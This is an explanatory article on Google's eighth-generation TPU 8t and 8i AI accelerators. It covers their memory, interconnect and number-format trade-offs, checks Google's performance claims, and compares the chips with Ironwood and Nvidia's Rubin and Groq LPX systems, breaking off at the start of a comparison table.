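# TPU 8 and Google's challenge to Nvidia in AI chips

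## AI accelerators, and how Google came to compete with Nvidia

The Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for artificial intelligence. On 22 April 2026, at its cloud computing conference in Las Vegas, Google announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the TPU 8t for building AI models and the TPU 8i for running them. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *Google Bets on New Chips to Boost AI Results, Challenging Nvidia* (2026) had reported that leading AI developers, including some of Google's biggest rivals, were stocking up on TPUs. This demand raised the question of how much business Google could take from Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing capacity.

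### What an accelerator does

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by those weights and adds up the results, layer after layer. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying one table of numbers by another. An ordinary processor (a CPU) can do it, but much of a CPU's area is taken up by circuits that work out which instruction comes next. An AI accelerator uses that area for arithmetic. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's first TPU, in which control circuits took up just 2% of the chip. Its main part was a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Numbers move through the grid in step, from each multiplier to its neighbour, which saves the energy of going back to memory for every calculation. Nvidia's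 graphics processing units (GPUs), which are also used for AI, were originally designed for computer graphics, which also requires doing one simple calculation on many numbers at once.

Chip makers state the peak speed of an accelerator in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A teraFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, and an exaFLOPS is a million times that. The figure depends on the number format. A floating-point number has an exponent, which sets how large or small it can be, and a fraction, which sets its precision. BF16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced with its second TPU, has 8 bits of exponent and only 7 of fraction, because Google's engineers found that range matters more than precision in neural networks. FP8 and FP4 use 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can process more of them each second. *Google's Training Supercomputers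 from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2025 TPU, Ironwood, a peak of 2,307 teraFLOPS at BF16 and 4,614 at FP8. Comparing a new chip at FP4 with an old one at FP8 therefore overstates the improvement.

### Training, inference and the limits of memory

Training builds a model from data by running through batches of examples and adjusting the model's weights after each batch, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, usually while a person waits.

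*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference for the language models behind chatbots into two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) together, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit, much as in training. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *A3C3* (2026), a paper on designing algorithms and accelerators together, explains that the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for every new token.

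When a chip decodes for a single user, it spends far more time reading weights from memory than doing arithmetic, as a rough calculation shows. A model with 100 billion weights at one byte each takes up 100 gigabytes. Ironwood can read 7,300 gigabytes a second from its memory, so one pass over the weights takes about 14 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, which takes about 0.04 milliseconds at Ironwood's peak FP8 speed. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling their speed would barely shorten the time per token. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, in which the chip computes the next token for many users during one pass over the weights. On these figures, it would take around 300 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy.

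Memory limits how many users a chip can serve in one batch, because each user needs a separate key-value cache. This cache stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation so that the chip doesn't have to compute them again. It grows in proportion to the length of the prompt and the answer, so it becomes large with long documents and with "reasoning" models, which generate long stretches of hidden text before they reply.

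Many recent models add to the pressure on memory by using a design called mixture of experts. Each layer that uses this design has many sub-networks, called experts, but only a few of them process any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 in each such layer. The design lets a model grow much larger without a matching increase in arithmetic, but all the experts still have to be stored in memory.

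That memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the accelerator in the same package and connect to it through a thousand or more pins per stack. HBM is fast, but memory has not kept up with processors. Ma and Patterson note that the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) rose 17-fold. A gigabyte of HBM also cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023.

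The largest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, so the links between chips matter too. During training, the chips regularly exchange large blocks of data to combine the adjustments each has calculated, so the capacity of the links matters most. In decode, the messages are small and frequent, and the delay on each one becomes more important. Mixture-of-experts models add to this delay because each token's data has to travel to whichever chips hold the chosen experts.

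Ma and Patterson, both at Google, wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet designed a GPU or TPU solely for language-model inference. Inference versions had usually been training systems with fewer chips or less memory. Google announced the TPU 8i in April 2026.

### Google's TPUs up to Ironwood

Google had talked about putting special chips in its data centres since 2006, but had decided each time that its spare capacity could do the work almost for free. That changed in 2013, when Google forecast that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognise speech would force it to double its data centres. It started an urgent project and had the first TPU running in its data centres 15 months later. The chip did only inference, using 8-bit whole numbers, so Google bought GPUs for training.

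In their 2017 paper, Jouppi and colleagues reported that the TPU ran Google's own applications about 15 to 30 times as fast as the Nvidia K80 GPU or the Intel processor in the same data centres, and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The comparison somewhat favoured the TPU, because Google required error protection on the memory, which ruled out Nvidia's newer Maxwell GPUs, and ran the K80 with its higher clock speed switched off. The TPU's weak point was memory speed, which held back four of the six applications, and the team estimated that the K80's memory would have tripled the TPU's useful output. According to a history by Google Cloud, Google built more than 100,000 of these chips for advertising, search, speech and the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

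The second generation, TPU v2, improved memory and supported training. HBM gave it about 30 times the first chip's memory speed. It could also do floating-point arithmetic, and Google's own links joined 256 chips into a "pod" that works as one machine. Google announced TPU v2 in May 2017, along with a plan to offer it through its cloud service. Until then, TPUs had mostly served Google itself, according to TOP500, a site that covers supercomputers. In February 2018, outside customers could rent a board for $6.50 an hour. Each board had four chips and 64 gigabytes of HBM, according to a Google announcement carried by insideHPC (2018).

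Later generations kept the same basic layout and made it bigger. The table gives figures from the 2026 history by Jouppi and colleagues, which covers training TPUs and omits versions such as Trillium, the inference-focused sixth generation from 2024.

| Generation | Year | Peak speed per chip at BF16 (teraFLOPS) | HBM per chip (GiB) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
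| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 700 | 256 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 900 | 1,024 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1,200 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 8,960 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7,300 | 9,216 |

Google's chips have developed the same imbalance as Nvidia's. Between TPU v2 and Ironwood, arithmetic speed per chip rose 50-fold, memory bandwidth about tenfold, and the combined capacity of each chip's links less than 2.5-fold, from 248 to 600 gigabytes a second. The peak speed of a whole pod grew far more. Jouppi and colleagues put that rise at 3,600-fold, although they measure Ironwood at FP8 and TPU v2 at BF16. With BF16 for both, the rise is about 1,800-fold. An Ironwood pod also pools 1.77 petabytes of HBM that any chip in it can address directly, which Jouppi and colleagues call a record for AI supercomputers.

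Pods of this size depend on optical circuit switches, which Google added with TPU v4. The switches use tiny moving mirrors to redirect light between blocks of 64 chips. A spare block anywhere in the pod can replace one that fails, and Google can use each block as soon as it is installed instead of waiting for the whole machine.

Broadcom, an American chip company, has worked with Google on TPUs since the programme began. According to Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the chip industry, Broadcom turns Google's specifications into a design that a factory can make, supplies the circuits that move data on and off the chip at high speed, and coordinates production with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. SemiAnalysis, another research firm, wrote that Google did most of the design for the generations up to the fifth, and that Broadcom's contribution, in the middle and later stages, varied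 from chip to chip.

Google announced Ironwood in April 2025 and pitched it, in the words of SiliconANGLE's *Two new TPUs to power the next wave of AI training* (2026), as "a single, massive flagship platform for the inference era". Google dropped the single-flagship approach with the eighth generation.

### Nvidia's lead on the eve of the launch

Nvidia's GPUs were well suited to neural networks before there was much demand for chips to run them. In the early 2010s researchers found that networks with many layers worked far better than older methods if they had enough computing power, which GPUs supplied. Training used floating-point arithmetic, which GPUs already did well and Google's first TPU could not do. Researchers wrote their programs in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so newcomers found software that already worked on Nvidia's chips. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, units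 specialised for deep learning, to its V100 GPU, which made the GPU much more like a TPU.

An AI boom followed OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its data-centre revenue reached $193.7 billion in the financial year that ended on 25 January 2026, up 68% from the year before (Nvidia, 2026).

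The research group Epoch AI estimated around January 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon accounting for much of the rest. That capacity was built up over several years, so the share is a poor guide to who was winning new orders. Epoch AI counts chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, Nvidia's 2022 GPU, based on its peak 8-bit speed. The method ignores memory and the links between chips, and Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training. The 60% figure is less reliable for inference, where performance often depends on memory speed.

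In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimated that Google owned computing capacity equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than any other company. TPUs provided almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. Nvidia chips provided most of the capacity at the other big American cloud companies.

### Why a cloud company wants its own chip

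Nvidia's GPUs are merchant chips, made for sale to anyone. The TPU began as a custom chip, which a company designs mainly for its own services. One reason to design a custom chip is price. In the last quarter before the TPU 8 launch, Nvidia's gross margin was 75%, so goods that customers bought for $100 cost Nvidia about $25. A company with its own chip keeps some of the difference, but it has to pay its own engineers and a partner like Broadcom, which also expects a profit. Those design costs only make sense when spread over a great many chips. Google could be sure of using that many because it had search, advertising and YouTube to run.

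AFP's *Google unveils latest chips for powering AI, digital agents* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon also make their own chips to control the designs and depend less on Nvidia's sought-after GPUs. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, argues that designing the chip, network, software and AI model together yields far more speed and efficiency than designing them separately. Nvidia's chips, by contrast, have to suit many customers, few of whom will share details of their next model with Nvidia years in advance.

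Designing and installing a chip takes two to three years, so one made to fit today's models may not fit the models it ends up running. TPU v2 came out before the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. By 2026 transformers made up 74% of Google's work on its training TPUs, and the chips' basic layout handled them well enough. Jouppi and colleagues think this vindicates the design. They are judging their own employer's product, but five generations on one design is decent evidence.

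Google still buys from Nvidia, which in February 2026 named Google Cloud among the first companies that would offer Rubin, its next generation of GPUs. Cloud customers want Nvidia's GPUs, often because their software already runs on them. But two weeks before the launch of TPU 8, Reuters reported in *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google’s custom AI chips* (2026) that demand for custom chips had surged as businesses looked for alternatives to Nvidia's costly GPUs. Google's rivals were also signing up for TPUs, which were starting to look like merchant chips. This was awkward for Nvidia because Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle provided around half of its revenue from flagship AI chips in 2023–2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google and Amazon were already making accelerators in large numbers, and Microsoft and Meta had smaller programmes.

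## How the TPU 8t and TPU 8i work

A chip built for both training and inference has some circuits that sit idle during each job but still take up area and part of the power budget. Google gave this as a reason for making two chips when it presented TPU 8 at Hot Chips, a yearly chip design conference. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, Google had roughly alternated between designs that favoured training and designs that favoured inference before it announced one of each in 2026.

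Google made the decision several years ago because chips take a long time to design. Vahdat writes that Google expected demand for inference to grow as customers deployed large models. AI agents, programs that carry out a task by calling a model repeatedly, then strengthened the case for separate chips, because a delay too short to notice in one answer adds up over hundreds of consecutive calls.

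Both chips can run training and inference. Google's technical description, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), recommends the 8t for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the 8i for inference and post-training, which refines the model afterwards. Much post-training is reinforcement learning: the model produces many trial answers, a program scores them, and the system adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the trial answers is inference, so the 8i suits that step.

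The table compares the two chips with Ironwood. The figures for TPU 8 come mostly from Gupta and Mugazambi, and those for Ironwood mostly from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. SRAM is a small, very fast memory on the chip itself.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Training and inference | Pre-training | Inference and post-training |
| Peak speed per chip (petaFLOPS) | 4.6 at FP8 | 12.6 at FP4 | 10.1 at FP4 |
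| HBM per chip (GB) | 192 | 216 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 7,380 | 6,528 | 8,601 |
| On-chip SRAM (MB) | 128 | 128 | 384 |
| Links to other chips (terabits per second, both directions) | 9.6 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Layout of the links | 3D torus | 3D torus | Boardfly |

The 8i is the larger chip, although its peak speed is lower. For each petaFLOPS of arithmetic it can read about 850 gigabytes a second from memory, against about 520 for the 8t. It has eight stacks of HBM and the 8t has six. (heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the 8t four stacks, but Google showed six at Hot Chips, and six stacks of 36 gigabytes make 216.)

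### The TPU 8t: arithmetic on a large scale

The 8t is built around its matrix unit, a much-developed version of the grid of multipliers in Google's first TPU. Numbers move from HBM into the on-chip SRAM, pass through the matrix unit, and return to the SRAM, according to StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish*. A compiler, which translates the model into instructions for the chip, schedules these steps before the model runs, whereas a GPU does more of this scheduling during the run.

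Planning work in advance helps keep thousands of chips synchronized. It works less well when the workload changes unpredictably, as in a mixture-of-experts model, where one expert may receive many tokens and another hardly any.

A second unit, the vector unit, handles the steps between matrix multiplications, such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one. If the vector unit falls behind, the matrix unit sits idle. Google changed the balance between the two units in the 8t so that more of the vector work can happen while the matrix unit is running.

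**SparseCore.** Some models need a few scattered pieces of data instead of large blocks. A system that recommends videos, for example, may keep a row of numbers for every video and every user, in tables that can reach a petabyte. To rank a few dozen videos, it fetches a few dozen rows scattered across them. A grid of multipliers is badly suited to this, so the 8t has separate units called SparseCores to fetch and combine these rows.

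Google has put SparseCores in its training chips since TPU v4, originally for advertising and recommendations. StorageReview points out that mixture-of-experts models give them a second use. The system has to sort tokens by expert and send each one to the right chip, then collect the experts' results and put them back in order. Like advertising and recommendations, this involves fetching and combining scattered data, which the SparseCores can do while the matrix unit keeps multiplying.

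**FP4.** The 8t's matrix unit can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, which Gupta and Mugazambi say doubles its throughput. The chip also moves half as much data per number as it does at FP8.

The drawback is low precision, since a 4-bit number can have only 16 values. Training makes many tiny adjustments to the weights, and most would be lost if the chip rounded each weight to the nearest of those 16 values. StorageReview explains that training software therefore keeps a master copy of the weights in a 32-bit format and uses FP4 for the temporary copies that go through the matrix unit. At Hot Chips, Google acknowledged that some operations don't work in FP4 at all. A training run mixes formats, so its average speed is below the FP4 peak.

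**The pod.** Google's headline figures for a full pod, which it calls a superpod, follow directly from the figures for one chip:

- 9,600 chips × 12.6 petaFLOPS = 120,960 petaFLOPS, or about 121 exaFLOPS
- 9,600 chips × 216 gigabytes = 2,073,600 gigabytes, or about 2 petabytes of HBM

The pod has 300 racks of 32 chips each. The 121 exaFLOPS is the sum of the chips' peak speeds and doesn't account for the time they spend waiting for one another.

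The links between the chips form a 3D torus. Each chip connects directly to six neighbours, two along each of three axes. The last chip in every row connects back to the first.

Rings suit the way chips combine their results during training. Suppose 16 chips in a ring have each processed a different part of a batch, and all of them need the sum of the adjustments. Each chip cuts its list of adjustments into 16 pieces and sends one piece to the next chip, which adds its own version of that piece and passes on the total. After 15 steps, every chip holds one finished piece. Another 15 steps carry the finished pieces to all the other chips. Every link is busy at every step, and each message travels only to the next chip.

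Developers can use the other two axes to divide the model itself. StorageReview describes a typical arrangement in which chips along one axis split the data, chips along another split the matrices within each layer, and chips along the third hold successive layers.

**Virgo.** The largest training runs need more than one pod. Google used to connect pods through its general data-centre network, but the 8t has its own network, called Virgo. One Virgo network joins more than 134,000 chips, or about 14 full pods, with a combined peak of roughly 1,700 exaFLOPS at FP4.

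An ordinary data-centre network has several layers of switches, and the upper layers usually have less capacity than the lower ones. This saves money and does little harm when most traffic runs between customers and servers. In training, all the chips exchange data at the same moment and wait for the slowest, so an upper layer with too little capacity slows the whole run. Virgo has two layers with equal capacity, made from switches with many ports. It can carry 47 petabits a second between two equal halves of the chips. Google also says the delay on a lightly used network is 40% lower than before.

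Virgo is still far slower than the links inside a pod. Ironwood has 100 gigabits a second per chip on the data-centre network, and Google promises up to 400 for the 8t. That is a few per cent of what the chip's links inside the pod can carry, so developers have to keep most of the communication within each pod. Google says its software can spread one training run over more than a million chips with almost no loss of efficiency, but StorageReview notes that no system of that size exists yet.

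**Storage.** A training run keeps reading new data and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart after a failure. On earlier TPUs, this data passed through the memory of the host, the ordinary server processor that manages a group of accelerators, so each move took two transfers. TPUDirect, new in the 8t, lets the network card read and write the TPU's HBM directly. Nvidia has had an equivalent for years.

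Google says the 8t can access storage ten times as fast as Ironwood, at a total of 10 terabytes a second. At that rate, saving a 200-terabyte checkpoint takes 20 seconds, compared with more than three minutes at a tenth of the speed, and a long run saves many checkpoints.

The host processor prepares data and distributes work to the TPUs, so a slow host leaves them idle. Earlier TPUs relied on x86 hosts from other companies, but both April chips use Axion, an Arm-based processor that Google designed. ServeTheHome's *Google TPU 8i for Inference and TPU 8t for Training Announced* reports one Axion for every two TPUs on the 8i.

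Google measures reliability by "goodput", the share of time a system spends on useful work rather than on failures, restarts or stalled networks. Vahdat says the target for the 8t is more than 97%. At 97%, a 30-day training run would lose almost 22 hours.

Failures are routine at this scale. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a pod of 9,600 would lose about five a day. When a chip fails, the optical switches connect a spare, and the run resumes from its last checkpoint. If only a link fails, the system can reroute the traffic without stopping. The chips also test themselves when idle to catch faults early. Heat makes faults more likely, and Google now cools the optical parts with liquid as well as the chips, which it had not done before.

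The 97% goodput figure is a design target, not a measured result. Goodput is the share of time spent on useful training, so a pod could reach 97% while its matrix units ran at half their peak speed.

### The TPU 8i: memory and delay

In decode for a single user, the time per token is mainly the time it takes to read the weights, which is their size divided by the memory bandwidth. For a model with 100 gigabytes of weights:

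- TPU 8i: 100 ÷ 8,601 = 0.0116 seconds, or 11.6 milliseconds
- Ironwood: 100 ÷ 7,380 = 13.6 milliseconds
- TPU 8t: 100 ÷ 6,528 = 15.3 milliseconds

A single chip serving one user can therefore produce at most 86 tokens a second on the 8i, 74 on Ironwood and 65 on the 8t. The 8t is slower at this task than its predecessor, Ironwood, despite its much higher peak speed, because arithmetic is not the limit.

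There are two obvious ways to shorten the wait. One is to store the weights in FP4, which halves them to 50 gigabytes and cuts the 8i's wait to 5.8 milliseconds. The other is to divide the model among several chips that read at the same time. With eight 8i chips, each reads an eighth of the weights in about 1.5 milliseconds. But the chips then have to combine their results in every layer before starting the next, and these exchanges begin to take up much of the time. Most of the 8i's new features deal with either reading from memory or these exchanges.

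The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of on-chip SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. SRAM is roughly ten times as fast as HBM, according to StorageReview. Google chose the size with the key-value cache in mind.

Vahdat's claim that the SRAM can keep a model's "active working set entirely on-chip" needs some qualification. One chip's SRAM would hold less than half a per cent of a 100-gigabyte model, so the weights still come from HBM unless the operator spreads them over hundreds of chips. The cache may not fit either. Its size per token varies greatly between models, but at 100 kilobytes per token, 384 megabytes would hold 3,840 tokens, or several pages of text. A long document would need the SRAM of many chips. The 1,024 chips that can be active in a pod have 393 gigabytes of SRAM in total, enough for nearly 4 million tokens at the same rate. That is useful for serving many short conversations,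 but much less so for long ones.

The 8t has one large core for matrix work, while the 8i has two smaller ones, each with four stacks of HBM. In training, the matrices are big enough to keep one large core busy. Inference alternates short bursts of arithmetic with gaps while the chip chooses the next token or waits for other chips. According to StorageReview, having two cores lets one work while the other waits.

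**The Collectives Acceleration Engine.** A collective is an operation in which many chips pool their results. A model with 60 layers and two collectives in each needs 120 of them for every token. If each one took 10 microseconds, they would add 1.2 milliseconds, nearly as long as the eight chips in the example above take to read the weights.

The 8i has a dedicated circuit for this work, the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which replaces Ironwood's four SparseCores. It sits on a separate piece of silicon beside the network connections, where it can add up results from other chips as they arrive, without sending them to the main cores or to HBM. Google says this cuts the on-chip delay by up to a factor of five. That figure excludes the time messages spend travelling between chips, which depends on the network.

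**Boardfly.** The torus is poor at carrying tokens to experts on distant chips, because each message has to pass through all the chips on the way. Google compares the two layouts for 1,024 chips. As a torus, these form a block of 8 by 8 by 16, the same shape that Google offers customers who rent 1,024 Ironwood chips. Because each row is a ring, a message never has to go more than halfway round:

8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops

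Boardfly brings this down to seven by arranging the chips in three levels. Four chips share a board. Eight boards form a group of 32 chips, and copper cables connect every board in the group to every other. Up to 36 groups make a pod of 1,152 chips, in which optical switches connect every group to every other. (Only 1,024 chips are active at a time, and the other 128 are presumably spares.)

Gupta and Mugazambi don't show how they arrive at seven, but the number of cables explains it. Each board has 16 outside connections and uses 11 of them within its group. That leaves five per board, or 40 for the group, which is enough for a direct link to each of the 35 other groups. The longest journey then goes as follows:

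1. One hop across the first board, to the chip with the right copper cable.
2. One hop by copper to the board that has a link to the destination group.
3. One hop across that board.
4. One hop by optical link to the destination group.
5. One hop across the board where the message arrives.
6. One hop by copper to the destination board.
7. One hop across that board to the destination chip.

This count assumes that any two chips on a board are one hop apart. Google describes the four chips as fully connected in its diagram but as a ring in its text. In a ring, opposite chips would be two hops apart.

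The 56% cut, from 16 hops to seven, applies only to the longest journey. The average journey is eight hops in the torus and, by a rough count, between five and six in Boardfly, so the typical saving is about a third. Boardfly's average is closer to its maximum because nearly all pairs of chips are in different groups. Google claims up to 50% less delay for communication-heavy work, which is plausible as a best case. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, fewer hops help when tokens travel between experts, and also when an agent takes many steps, because the delays add up until the user notices them.

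Google kept the torus for training because training traffic runs mostly between neighbouring chips, where Boardfly's shortcuts help little. The torus also scales to 9,600 chips while connecting each one to only six neighbours.

### How much better than Ironwood?

Google says an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod. Hale gives the figures as 121 and 42.5 exaFLOPS, a ratio of 2.85, in *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era*. The technology site i-SCOOP reports that Google's comparison uses FP4 figures for both pods. But 42.5 exaFLOPS is the FP8 performance of 9,216 Ironwood chips, at 4.614 petaFLOPS per chip.

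SemiAnalysis notes that Ironwood has no circuits for FP4 arithmetic, so it would process a 4-bit model no faster than an 8-bit one. The 2.85 ratio is therefore a fair comparison of peak speeds for developers who can train in FP4, but those who stay with FP8 will get a much smaller speedup.

Gupta and Mugazambi list only an FP4 speed for the 8t, but they say FP4 doubles the matrix unit's throughput, which implies about 6.3 petaFLOPS at FP8. A full pod would then reach 60.5 exaFLOPS at FP8, 1.4 times as much as an Ironwood pod. The 2.85-fold increase therefore combines a doubling from the number format, a 37% gain in speed per chip, and 4% more chips.

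Memory has improved less. An 8t pod has 17% more HBM than an Ironwood pod, but its total memory bandwidth is about 8% lower because each chip reads its memory more slowly. Google focused on arithmetic and on the links, which are twice as fast. This is a reasonable choice for a chip that mostly trains models.

ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* describes the 8t as about 2.8 times more powerful than Ironwood, which is the ratio of peak speeds per pod. Gupta and Mugazambi's similar figure of up to 2.7 is for training performance per dollar. They don't explain how they measured it, but 2.7 is also the ratio of the two chips' peak speeds, 12.6 to 4.6. The claim may therefore just compare peak speeds in different number formats, at about the same cost per chip. If so, the gain per dollar at FP8 would also be closer to 1.4.

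Google claims the 8i delivers up to 80% more performance per dollar, particularly when a large mixture-of-experts model has to respond quickly. Memory bandwidth rose by only 17%, so the rest of the gain would have to come from the larger SRAM, faster exchanges between chips, FP4 or a lower cost. The claim is strongest for the work that Boardfly and the Collectives Acceleration Engine were made for, and there is no reason to expect an 80% gain for a small model that fits on one chip.

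The 8i's speed at FP8 is uncertain. heise online reports 11.6 exaFLOPS at FP8 for a pod of 1,152 chips, but that is also their combined speed at FP4, at 10.1 petaFLOPS each. Either the 8i runs both formats at the same speed, which would make it 2.2 times as fast as Ironwood at FP8, or one of the labels is wrong and the advantage may be as small as 9%. FP8 speed matters less for producing tokens one at a time than for training.

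Google also says that both chips do up to twice as much work per watt as Ironwood. This may be the most valuable improvement, because data centres are now short of electricity as well as chips, according to Vahdat. All these comparisons are Google's own, and SemiAnalysis was still waiting to include the 8i in InferenceX, its public benchmark of inference systems.

### Two more versions, and when customers can have them

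On 9 November 2026, Google announced the TPU 8tx and the TPU 8i Max as additions to the April pair (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Neither needed a new main chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, and the 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package. Google says that reusing parts this way lets it deliver a specialised system in months instead of years.

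The 8tx is for confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data when they store it or send it over a network, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) explains that the 8tx does this inside a secure enclave, an area the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine. The enclave protects both the customer's data and the model's weights, which may belong to someone else. Google is aiming the system at governments and regulated businesses.

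The 8tx also differs from the 8t in its network and host processor. It connects its chips with Boardfly instead of a torus, which suits its main job of inference. Its host is an AMD EPYC processor instead of Google's Axion, probably because Google's audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86 processors, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* suggests. Customers who choose the 8tx for its security may give up some speed. If its memory is the same as the 8t's, it will need 15.3 milliseconds to read 100 gigabytes, about a third longer than the 8i.

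The 8i Max is for models with very long context windows. The context window is the amount of text or other material a model can take into account at once. Google's Gemini models accept a million tokens, or around 750,000 words. If each token needs 100 kilobytes of cache, a full window needs 100 gigabytes, far more than the SRAM of any one chip. If a model has to read the whole cache for every new token, each read takes 11.6 milliseconds on the 8i, the same as reading its weights.

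Tom's Hardware calculates that doubling everything in the package should give the 8i Max about 20.2 petaFLOPS at FP4, 768 megabytes of SRAM and 17,200 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. It could then read the 100 gigabytes in 5.8 milliseconds. Two separate 8i chips could in principle do the same, so the Max's advantage is that its two chips sit closer together and a rack holds twice as many. Google has not said how much HBM the Max has. Dotson reports that the amount doubles, but on its product page Google promises only double the bandwidth.

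None of the four is yet generally available, that is, open to any cloud customer as a regular product. In April, Vahdat wrote that the 8t and 8i would be generally available "later this year". Google updated its Cloud product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, after the November announcement, but the page still marks all four as "coming soon" and lists Ironwood as the newest generally available TPU. The label doesn't rule out earlier use by Google or selected customers.

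Google has given no dates for the 8tx and 8i Max, but 2027 is likely for both because so little of 2026 is left. The 8t and 8i, announced in April, could also slip into 2027. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives late 2027 for them, which contradicts Google's own schedule. Ironwood's release is a better guide. Google announced Ironwood in April 2025, opened a preview that November and made it generally available on 31 March 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU release notes*. If the 8t and 8i also take nearly a year, they will be generally available around April 2027.

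## TPU 8 against Nvidia's systems on performance and cost

TPU 8 will have to compete with Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, all designed by Nvidia. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that the rack had shipped, and the company's product page describes it as in full production.

Rubin succeeds Blackwell, which Nvidia sells in two main forms. Servers with eight GPUs use the B200 or the newer B300. The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 are racks with 72 GPUs closely related to the B200 and B300.

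According to Nvidia's specifications, each Rubin GPU can exchange 3 terabytes of data a second with the others in its rack over NVLink, whose switches put any two of them one hop apart. For traffic outside the rack, each GPU has 0.45 terabytes a second over InfiniBand or Ethernet, the usual data-centre networks.

Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which it can read at 19.2 terabytes a second. Nvidia first announced 22 terabytes a second, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to reach that speed, and it expected the first GPUs to reach about 20 terabytes a second.

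Nvidia gives peak FP4 speeds of 50 petaFLOPS for inference and 35 for training. The higher figure relies on sparsity, in which the chip drops two of every four intermediate values and skips the arithmetic for them. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) points out that Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. The 35 petaFLOPS figure doesn't rely on sparsity, so it is the better one to compare with Google's.

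### The Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia also sells a chip made only for inference, called a "language processing unit", or LPU. Nvidia licensed the technology from the start-up Groq in December 2025 under a non-exclusive deal, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data ...* (2026). A Groq 3 LPX rack holds 256 LPUs.

An LPU works from on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. Each has 500 megabytes, readable at 150 terabytes a second, nearly eight times the speed of a Rubin GPU's HBM. The drawback is capacity, since all 256 chips together have 128 gigabytes of SRAM, less than half the HBM of a single Rubin GPU.

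Nvidia sells the LPX as a companion to Rubin. According to Techzine's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin with Groq 3 LPX for agents*, the GPUs process the prompt and the LPUs handle decode. Nvidia describes this slightly differently, saying that both kinds of chip work on every layer of the model for every token during decode.

The LPX went into full production in August 2026. Nvidia reported a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which the LPX produced 3,400 tokens a second with prompts of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. The test used Gemma 4 31B, which takes up 31 gigabytes at one byte per weight and fits easily in one rack's SRAM. A model with a trillion weights would need 500 gigabytes even at half a byte per weight (FP4). Nvidia projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt for models of that size.

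Google has taken a different approach to the same goal. The TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of SRAM, not much less than an LPU, and 288 gigabytes of HBM in the same package. A customer needs only one kind of chip, but most of the model's weights still have to come from the HBM, which is slower than SRAM.

### One chip or one machine

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
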